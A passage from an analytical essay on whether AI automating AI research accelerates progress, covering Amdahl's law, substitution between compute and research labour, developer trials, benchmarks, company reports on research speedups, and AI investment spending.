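| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |

If coding makes up 50% of research work, making it ten times as fast already gives most of the possible gain from faster coding. Further improvements in AI's coding then do little for research unless AI also takes over some of the other work.

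Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. This is the CES formula with rho at minus infinity, which Kwa's model also uses. In practice, researchers do more coding when it takes less time. They might build a tool to inspect a training run they once would have judged by eye, or try ten versions of an idea instead of picking one. Some of this extra coding makes up for a shortage of other work. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for rho, the maximum speedup rises from twofold to eightfold when coding is half the work, and from fivefold to 125-fold when it is 80%.

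AI also creates work. If coding took up half the working week and becomes instant, but checking the AI's code takes a tenth of the old week, the gain is 1.7-fold instead of twofold.

There is some evidence of both effects among scientists in general. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that is about a 1.2-fold productivity gain. They put most of the saved time into more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to check AI's output. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and many of the paper's authors work for Google, which sells AI to scientists.

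Another complication is that p describes how researchers spend their time now, not how much time the work requires. If a team spends a fifth of its week in meetings to coordinate its programmers, some of those meetings will disappear when AI does the programming. Amdahl's law would count all the meetings as work that AI can't speed up.

### Why the same researcher can report two different gains

Changes in the mix of work also make productivity hard to define. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and keep those hours the same after AI makes coding ten times as fast.

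Last year's weekly work would now take 22 hours (2 of coding and 20 of everything else) instead of 40, so by that measure productivity has risen 1.8-fold. But the work done in a 40-hour week this year would have taken 220 hours without AI, 200 of them on coding, which implies a 5.5-fold rise.

Both calculations are correct, and the gain in useful research usually lies between them. The gain is 3.2-fold in the Cobb-Douglas form, which predicts that the researcher will keep splitting their time equally. A staff survey can therefore give very different results depending on whether people answer with their old or new work in mind.

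The difference matters at AI companies because much of what their staff do with AI is work they would not otherwise have done. In a 2025 survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, respondents said this was true of about 27% of their work with Claude. Some of that work was probably valuable, but people short of time tend to skip their least valuable work first.

### Trials with software developers

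Randomised trials don't rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics company. Access to an AI assistant raised output by 26%, and newer staff gained more than experienced staff.

In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI.

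The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes ten hours by hand, they thought it took eight hours with AI when it really took about twelve. If a reported twofold gain were overstated by the same factor, the real gain would be about 1.3-fold.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, since the tools dated from early 2025. One likely reason for it is that the developers knew their projects far better than the AI did, which left less for the AI to contribute. But that may still apply to researchers who have spent years on an AI company's training code.

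METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These estimates probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A fair comparison group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful. METR announced in February 2026 that it would redesign the experiment.

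### Tests of research engineering

Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving AI the whole task. They cover only the parts of research that a program can score, but AI has improved very quickly on some benchmarks. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of results up to early 2026, lists scores on three of these.

CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, which involves installing software, running the code and reading the output. The best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. AI systems did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the competitions when the benchmark came out, and in 64.4% by February 2026.

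PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can take a small language model that has had only its initial training and make it better at things like mathematics and conversation. Models tuned by human teams scored 51%, while those tuned by the best AI agents scored 25–28%. The benchmark is closer to the real work of an AI company than a Kaggle competition is, because the agent has to choose its own data and training method. Newer AI models have come out since, so these scores are a minimum for what AI can do now.

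None of the three tests measures how well AI chooses what to work on, so AI could score 100% on all of them while people still made every decision about a company's research programme. In CORE-Bench, someone has already had the idea and run the experiment successfully. Kaggle's organisers choose the problem and the measure of success, and PostTrainBench specifies the goal.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

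The share of Google's new code generated by AI has tripled without a visible change in the pace of progress. It was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review this code. Google also said that agents and developers together had finished one complex code migration six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier.

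Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

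The figures for code are consistent, because AI can write every line of a change that a person steers. For example, a developer might tell an agent what to build, reject its first attempt and accept the second. That change would be a 3 or a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and at most about 12% of the changes could count as a 5. Code changes are among the easiest parts of research to automate, so the share for research as a whole is probably lower.

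The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, though the term can also suggest AI that improves itself without people. The article's definition would include a researcher asking Gemini to find a bug in the training code.

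Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without extra help. AI could then be a major factor in keeping the lab on its old trend without pushing it above that trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind than those in the October report.

The article also links AI's help to a faster release schedule, but this is weak evidence of faster progress because a company can split the same year's improvement into four releases instead of two. The October finding is better evidence about the pace because it is based on a measured trend in capabilities.

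### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) treats several of these quantities separately. Its inputs include how much the company's staff use coding agents, the cost of that use relative to human labour, and how researchers divide their time. Its outputs include lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. OpenAI says agents speed up its research but perform unevenly.

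Of these outputs, only the index measures progress directly. Agents can raise the number of experiments by running many small variations of one idea, and a company with a fixed supply of chips can raise it by making each experiment smaller. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, since a researcher may improve a program by deleting code.

How researchers divide their time could be more informative than any count of code. If AI were taking over coding, they should spend fewer hours on it and more on choosing experiments and interpreting results. By Amdahl's law, research labour could then go much faster only if AI also learned to do the work that fills most of their time.

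### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has reported larger effects than Google. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports that by May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold. In one case, an AI model fixed over 800 errors in an API and cut the error rate by a factor of 1,000.

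*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the overall speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. This is consistent with the eightfold rise in output. If coding used to take half of the staff's time and became eight times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8-fold. The pace of research could have risen by even less, since some of the extra code was probably of little value and experiments still needed chips.

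Anthropic was less certain in private. Brinsa describes a confidential version of the same report, which METR read. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

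The exact figure matters because companies use thresholds for automated research to decide when they need stronger safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

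### METR's measurement of the pace

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress at any AI company. METR spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free for the assessment.

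The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate is for improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It doesn't show that Anthropic finishes twice as many research projects, or that its models improve twice as fast at open-ended work. News reports made the result sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

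METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can rerun the year with the same staff and chips but no AI. Lorica reports that METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, is not the cause. Better research ideas or better organisation could also have contributed, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

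Outsiders can't properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. The company said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the question.

The result also contrasts with Google DeepMind's steady trend, which may be because Anthropic gets more out of AI in its research. But the acceleration in METR's data falls to 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included, and METR offers two explanations unrelated to how much AI helps. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

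## Whether automated research labour speeds up AI progress

AI can take over much of a company's research work without making the company's models improve much faster, as Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up suggests. If that remained true as AI took over the rest of the research, AI could automate research before any other kind of work without that automation driving the takeoff.

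Whether automated research labour speeds up AI progress depends on two quantities, r and rho. The returns to software research, r, determine whether the gains from better algorithms outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Rho, applied here to research labour and computing power, determines how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Automation could greatly increase the supply of research labour. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by roughly 500,000 tokens for one researcher's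 working day, which gives 20 million, and allow for a tenfold error either way.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

In 2023, Davidson estimated r at 1.25, half the 2.5 suggested by data on image recognition. The simulations used values from 0.8 to 5. Newer estimates include language models, but their measures of research input are still rough.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill measured research input in three fields by the number of published papers, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but extended well below 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

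Paper counts leave out compute, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Staff numbers grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on compute at 1.3. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing this by the growth in research input gives an r of 0.96. This method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

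*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly estimates r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. This estimate depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The paper cites estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development. With the same growth in inputs, these rates would give an r of about 0.4 and 2.1, respectively.

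All of these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that more computing power may have made some of the software gains possible, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps large models much more than small ones. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make r higher.

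Chan and colleagues apply Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to a scenario where AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back. On average across the three fields, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

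Ho and Whitfill show that this result is fragile. Past progress came from research labour and compute growing together, but automation would increase only the labour. If the two combine in the Cobb-Douglas form and compute has a weight of two thirds, only a third of r applies to the software loop. Their central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for the loop to sustain itself.

### The compute bottleneck objection

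The objection is that researchers can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, and tests need computing power. A million AI researchers could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but they would still have to wait for chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed supply of chips, progress would eventually slow down.

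Economists make the same objection with a CES function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues against the objection, sets it out as

pace of software progress = (½ × compute^rho + ½ × labour^rho)^(1/rho)

where compute and labour both start at 1. Erdil and Barnett took their value of rho, about −0.4, from US manufacturing. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research.

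Suppose research labour increases tenfold while compute stays at 1. With rho at −0.4, the labour term is 10^−0.4, or 0.40. The average of the labour and compute terms is 0.70, and raising that to the power 1/rho, or −2.5, gives 2.4. The same steps with rho at −0.2 give 2.8.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace at rho = −0.4 | Pace at rho = −0.2 | Pace at rho = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
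| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The value of rho makes little difference at first but a large difference later. METR's estimate of a speed-up of about two for Anthropic is therefore compatible with every column of the table and provides almost no evidence about where the ceiling is.

The choice of equal weights, which Forethought treats as a minor detail, affects the ceiling a lot. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 at a rho of −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at a rho of −0.4.

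### What AI companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other at AI companies. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If computing power can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution. A value below 1 means that, with a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour can increase research output only up to a limit.

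Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing power in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

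The contradiction arises because FLOP got much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than the price fell. Companies bought far more FLOP per researcher as the price fell, which looks like substitution of computing power for labour. But the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they needed those experiments and couldn't replace them with more staff.

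Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments at the same value for every company and year, so the second calculation can't show any change in that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The ratio is also in doubt, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for purposes other than final training runs.

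The FLOP-based estimate of the elasticity also depends on the method, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of progress. That ceiling would be roughly 300 times the current pace if labour and compute have equal weights.

Later papers have not settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's model of the software loop leaves out experimental compute.

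### Forethought's reply and its critics

Forethought gives seven reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. Two concern the quality of the evidence. Economists find rho hard to measure in any industry, and they usually measure it where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of −0.4, but it doesn't support a figure of −0.2.

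A third reason is that bottlenecks tend to weaken over time. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix. Forethought thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But some steps would still take time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more, and that nobody knows how much progress researchers could make by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

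Fourth, estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. Ho and Whitfill reply that there is very little data on how intelligence affects research, and that doubling intelligence may help either more or less than doubling staff.

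Forethought's fifth argument is that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Research labour and experiments then both grow during a software loop, which contradicts the objection's premise that one input stays fixed.

The critics' answer, in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, is that better algorithms also make the company's largest model more capable, so the company can run only as many experiments at that scale as before. Forethought responds that small experiments may be enough, and that software progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years even though the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen. But total computing power and research staff grew rapidly over those years, so the record doesn't show what would happen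 if the supply of chips stopped growing.

There is some evidence that small experiments are not enough. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that a team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. With a fixed supply of chips, AI would then stop improving however good the algorithms became.

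Sixth, Forethought finds the implied ceilings on the speed-up implausibly low. It doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a reason to take low ceilings seriously. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important task in drug design far more productive but has not by itself made drug design as a whole much faster.

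The last argument is that there are several routes to better AI, such as improved training data or better tools around existing models, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that some routes allow only limited gains. If a piece of code already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. And if a model's total cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, making one almost free does not reduce the cost of the other.

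Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. A software explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

### Tasks that stay hard

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed a framework for predicting how much AI will speed up any field of research. It uses three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks hold one another back. The third works like rho. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found negative values in every field, with a median of about −1. That study compared different teams of people, so the value for people and machines could differ.

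In Jones's main example, machines account for a third of research spending, close to the non-labour share of US research spending. At a rho of −1, machines that became infinitely good at their current tasks would make research only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still do everything else. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, with microscopes, buildings and other equipment making up the rest, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

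Taking over more human tasks helps much more. With infinitely productive machines, the most that AI can speed up research is

maximum speed-up = (⅔ × share of today's human tasks that people still do)^−2

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the maximum acceleration is fourfold. It is ninefold if AI takes over half and 225-fold if AI takes over 90%, since each halving of the remaining human share quadruples it. A tenfold acceleration is therefore impossible until AI has taken over slightly more than half of the tasks, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, the machine productivity needed for a tenfold acceleration falls as AI takes over more tasks, from about 100 times today's level at 60% to about ten times at 80%.

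These are immediate gains, which shrink later if ideas get harder to find. They also apply to a laboratory with a fixed budget rather than a fixed supply of chips, so it can move money saved on one task to another.

Jones expects superintelligent AI to bring enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. AI research has features of both. Its researchers work in code, but on Ho and Whitfill's figures, companies spend about twice as much on computing power as on people. If AI did all the human work infinitely well and a company put all the savings into experiments, research would go only 2.25 times as fast at a rho of −1.

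### How strong the software loop was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to work out whether AI companies had already passed the point at which progress accelerates without more people or chips. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. If r is 1, the self-improvement loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

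Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. Even if that figure were accurate and applied to all their research, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%. For each point to raise it by 15%, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

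The paper concludes that the loop was not yet strong enough but was probably getting stronger. The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, which supports that conclusion. But the threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a true fourfold gain would have passed.

### When a lead in research would be decisive

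A research-first takeoff would require both an r above 1 and small experiments that reliably predict what works at full scale. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers and more useful experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months, so automating AI research even a year or two before the rest of the economy could determine when AI becomes able to do other work.

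If researchers can only learn what they need from near-full-size experiments, the lead matters much less. With rho at −0.4, even a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress less than fivefold, and the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. The supply of chips would then determine how fast progress goes, whichever group of tasks AI had automated first.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the value of r needed for the loop to sustain itself depends on how much weight compute has. If labour and compute have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to be above 3, which is close to the top of Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models.

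A fast software loop could also have a narrow effect, making AI much better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, but only slowly better at the rest. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. In that case, research would advance quickly without bringing the automation of most other jobs much closer.

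The most direct way to measure the bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Such a trial would be cheaper with AI labour than with more human researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether the results hold at full scale would take a full-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford.

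## How software gains and economic growth feed each other

The software loop needs chips, and most of the money for them comes from outside AI research. The research in turn gives the wider economy more capable AI. Both effects have long delays. Economic output can rise years after a jump in AI's abilities, and investors can pay for chips years before AI earns the money back.

### Physical limits on output

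In the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive work raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion would increase output by much less than a factor of two.

A CES function with equal weights and a rho of −0.5 gives the same limit:

output = (½ × capital^−0.5 + ½ × cognitive work^−0.5)^−2

| Cognitive work | Output with the same capital | Output with twice the capital |
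|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 8 |

Doubling capital raises output by about 40% in the first row and doubles it in the last, where the ceiling therefore rises as fast as the economy can build machines. A richer economy can also build them faster. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by about 3% a year. If output quadruples and the economy still invests a quarter of it, capital grows by 28% a year, and in the last row so does output.

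This calculation leaves out physical labour, land and raw materials, any of which could slow construction. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that such limits matter less as people get richer, because they spend more on things that are valuable for their weight, such as semiconductors and medical devices. The hard part of making these goods may be research, design and coordination. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, also finds that many claims about physical limits lack robust evidence. But the forum post's argument works less well for power stations than for medical devices, and AI needs a lot of electricity.

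The fourfold limit also assumes that technology does not improve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In a forum summary of the paper, they expect very rapid progress, such as a century's worth in a decade, even with no software loop and no growth in computing power. New technology would let the same machines produce more, though extra research takes time to affect output.

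Better AI also raises output only a little while firms use it for the same few tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving at the historical rate, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Similarly, a large improvement in AI's ability to write code could have little effect on output until firms use AI for other kinds of work.

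### Deployment lags

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that AI's use will take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks. Growth could still be fast over that period. If output rose fourfold in those ten years, it would grow by an average of 15% a year, about five times the recent growth rate of the world economy. If use kept pace with AI's abilities, the spread would take only three years, and the same fourfold rise would mean average growth of 59% a year.

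Ten years would be fast by past standards. One prediction collected in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) assumes productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology. Only about a quarter of US establishments use AI so far.

The opposing argument is that very capable AI would remove many of the obstacles itself. Davidson suggests that a superhuman AI might quickly convince regulators, in good faith, to allow its wider use so that it could cure diseases. Firms might also need to reorganise less, because an AI that can learn a job the way a new employee does would fit into the existing workflow. Regulators who wanted to restrict AI would face strong commercial pressure from many sources. Epoch AI thinks strict regulation could prevent explosive growth but may be unlikely, given those commercial incentives and the falling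 cost of developing AI.

This argument is convincing for delays caused by paperwork or awkward software, but weaker for delays that people choose, such as refusing to let AI run a government. A persuasive AI might make those people more suspicious. AI also can't get a factory built just by persuading people, although it could help to plan one.

People who have thought hard about these obstacles still disagree widely. In *The Great Inflection*, an Asterisk debate about what happens once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, one participant put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and the other at 10% to 20%.

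### Selling the best AI or keeping it

AI companies may add to the lag by keeping their best systems for research. The choice matters because chips are scarce, and a chip running experiments can't serve a paying customer at the same time. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* reports that all the big cloud companies described their markets as limited by supply, not demand.

Davidson expects the incentive to hold AI back to last only until the software loop fizzles out. A company might then release superhuman AI all at once, and AI's economic impact could grow extremely fast after years of looking modest.

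How long a company can put research ahead of sales depends on its finances. A company with rich, patient investors can use most of its chips for research. One with debts to repay has to sell more of its AI, and serving customers leaves less computing power for developing the next model. The Full Takeoff Model doesn't cover company finances, and Davidson calls its lack of an explicit treatment of firms' profit incentives a significant weakness.

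### From growth to chips

In Davidson's model, economic growth speeds up AI research by raising spending on chips. But the supply of chips limits how much that spending can buy. Davidson pointed out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia, which had a large fraction of the market, sold only about $10 billion worth to data centres that year. A buyer with that much to spend would have had to settle for chips much less suited to AI. The supply of researchers is also limited, because a small field needs time to attract and train good people.

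Four years later, companies are spending several times that much. Five of them plan to invest up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion.

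Without SpaceX, the total is about $740 billion. The four largest spenders invested just over $200 billion in 2024, according to the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*. Spending has therefore grown roughly 90% a year, while Davidson expected worldwide spending on chips to grow 22% a year after "wake-up". Price rises account for part of the gap, because Davidson's figure excludes them. Meta raised its spending plan partly because components and data centres had become more expensive, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*.

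World output has grown by only about 3% a year, so it can't explain much of the increase in AI spending. Most of the increase has come from companies moving money into AI from elsewhere, which Davidson's model treats separately from AI's effect on growth.

### Present income and expected income

AI already brings in a lot of money. Microsoft's AI revenue had passed $37 billion a year by spring 2026, Ehsan reports, and Google's cloud business had an order backlog of more than $460 billion. Futurum puts OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's grew from roughly $1 billion a year at the end of 2024 to more than $9 billion in January 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are nearly a year old and were rising fast.

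Even so, AI revenue pays for only part of the investment. Microsoft's $37 billion in AI revenue, before subtracting the cost of running the AI, is about a fifth of its planned spending for 2026. The rest has to come from its other products or from investors. Microsoft can afford this because its operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest financial year. The other four companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and the five increasingly rely on debt.

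Total AI revenue can't be compared with total spending, because some of the money circulates within the industry. AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing power from the cloud companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* describes how Nvidia, which sells chips to the industry, has also become a major investor in AI developers and the companies that build their data centres. Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips may therefore depend on its own money.

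Promises of future spending depend even more on expectations. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have made commitments of that size. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. The total somewhat overstates the AI build-out, since it includes things like content deals, and some leases run for 30 years.

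Investors have started to worry about AI spending. When Alphabet reported an 82% rise in cloud revenue in July, investors were more concerned about its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative before that of the other companies, plans to have suppliers and customers cover more of the upfront cost, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report on Bloomberg's figures.

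How much automation would justify the spending depends on what AI companies can charge. The world's labour income is roughly $50 trillion a year, so if AI companies earned a dollar for every dollar of wages they replaced, they could cover a steady $828 billion a year by automating about 1.7% of work, ignoring running costs. If competition forced them to charge a tenth as much, they would have to automate about 17%, close to the 20% at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff. Investors who expect high prices could therefore justify the spending without expecting a takeoff, though expecting one could justify far more, as in GATE, where Potlogea and Ho found an optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025.

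### Forethought's three kinds of acceleration

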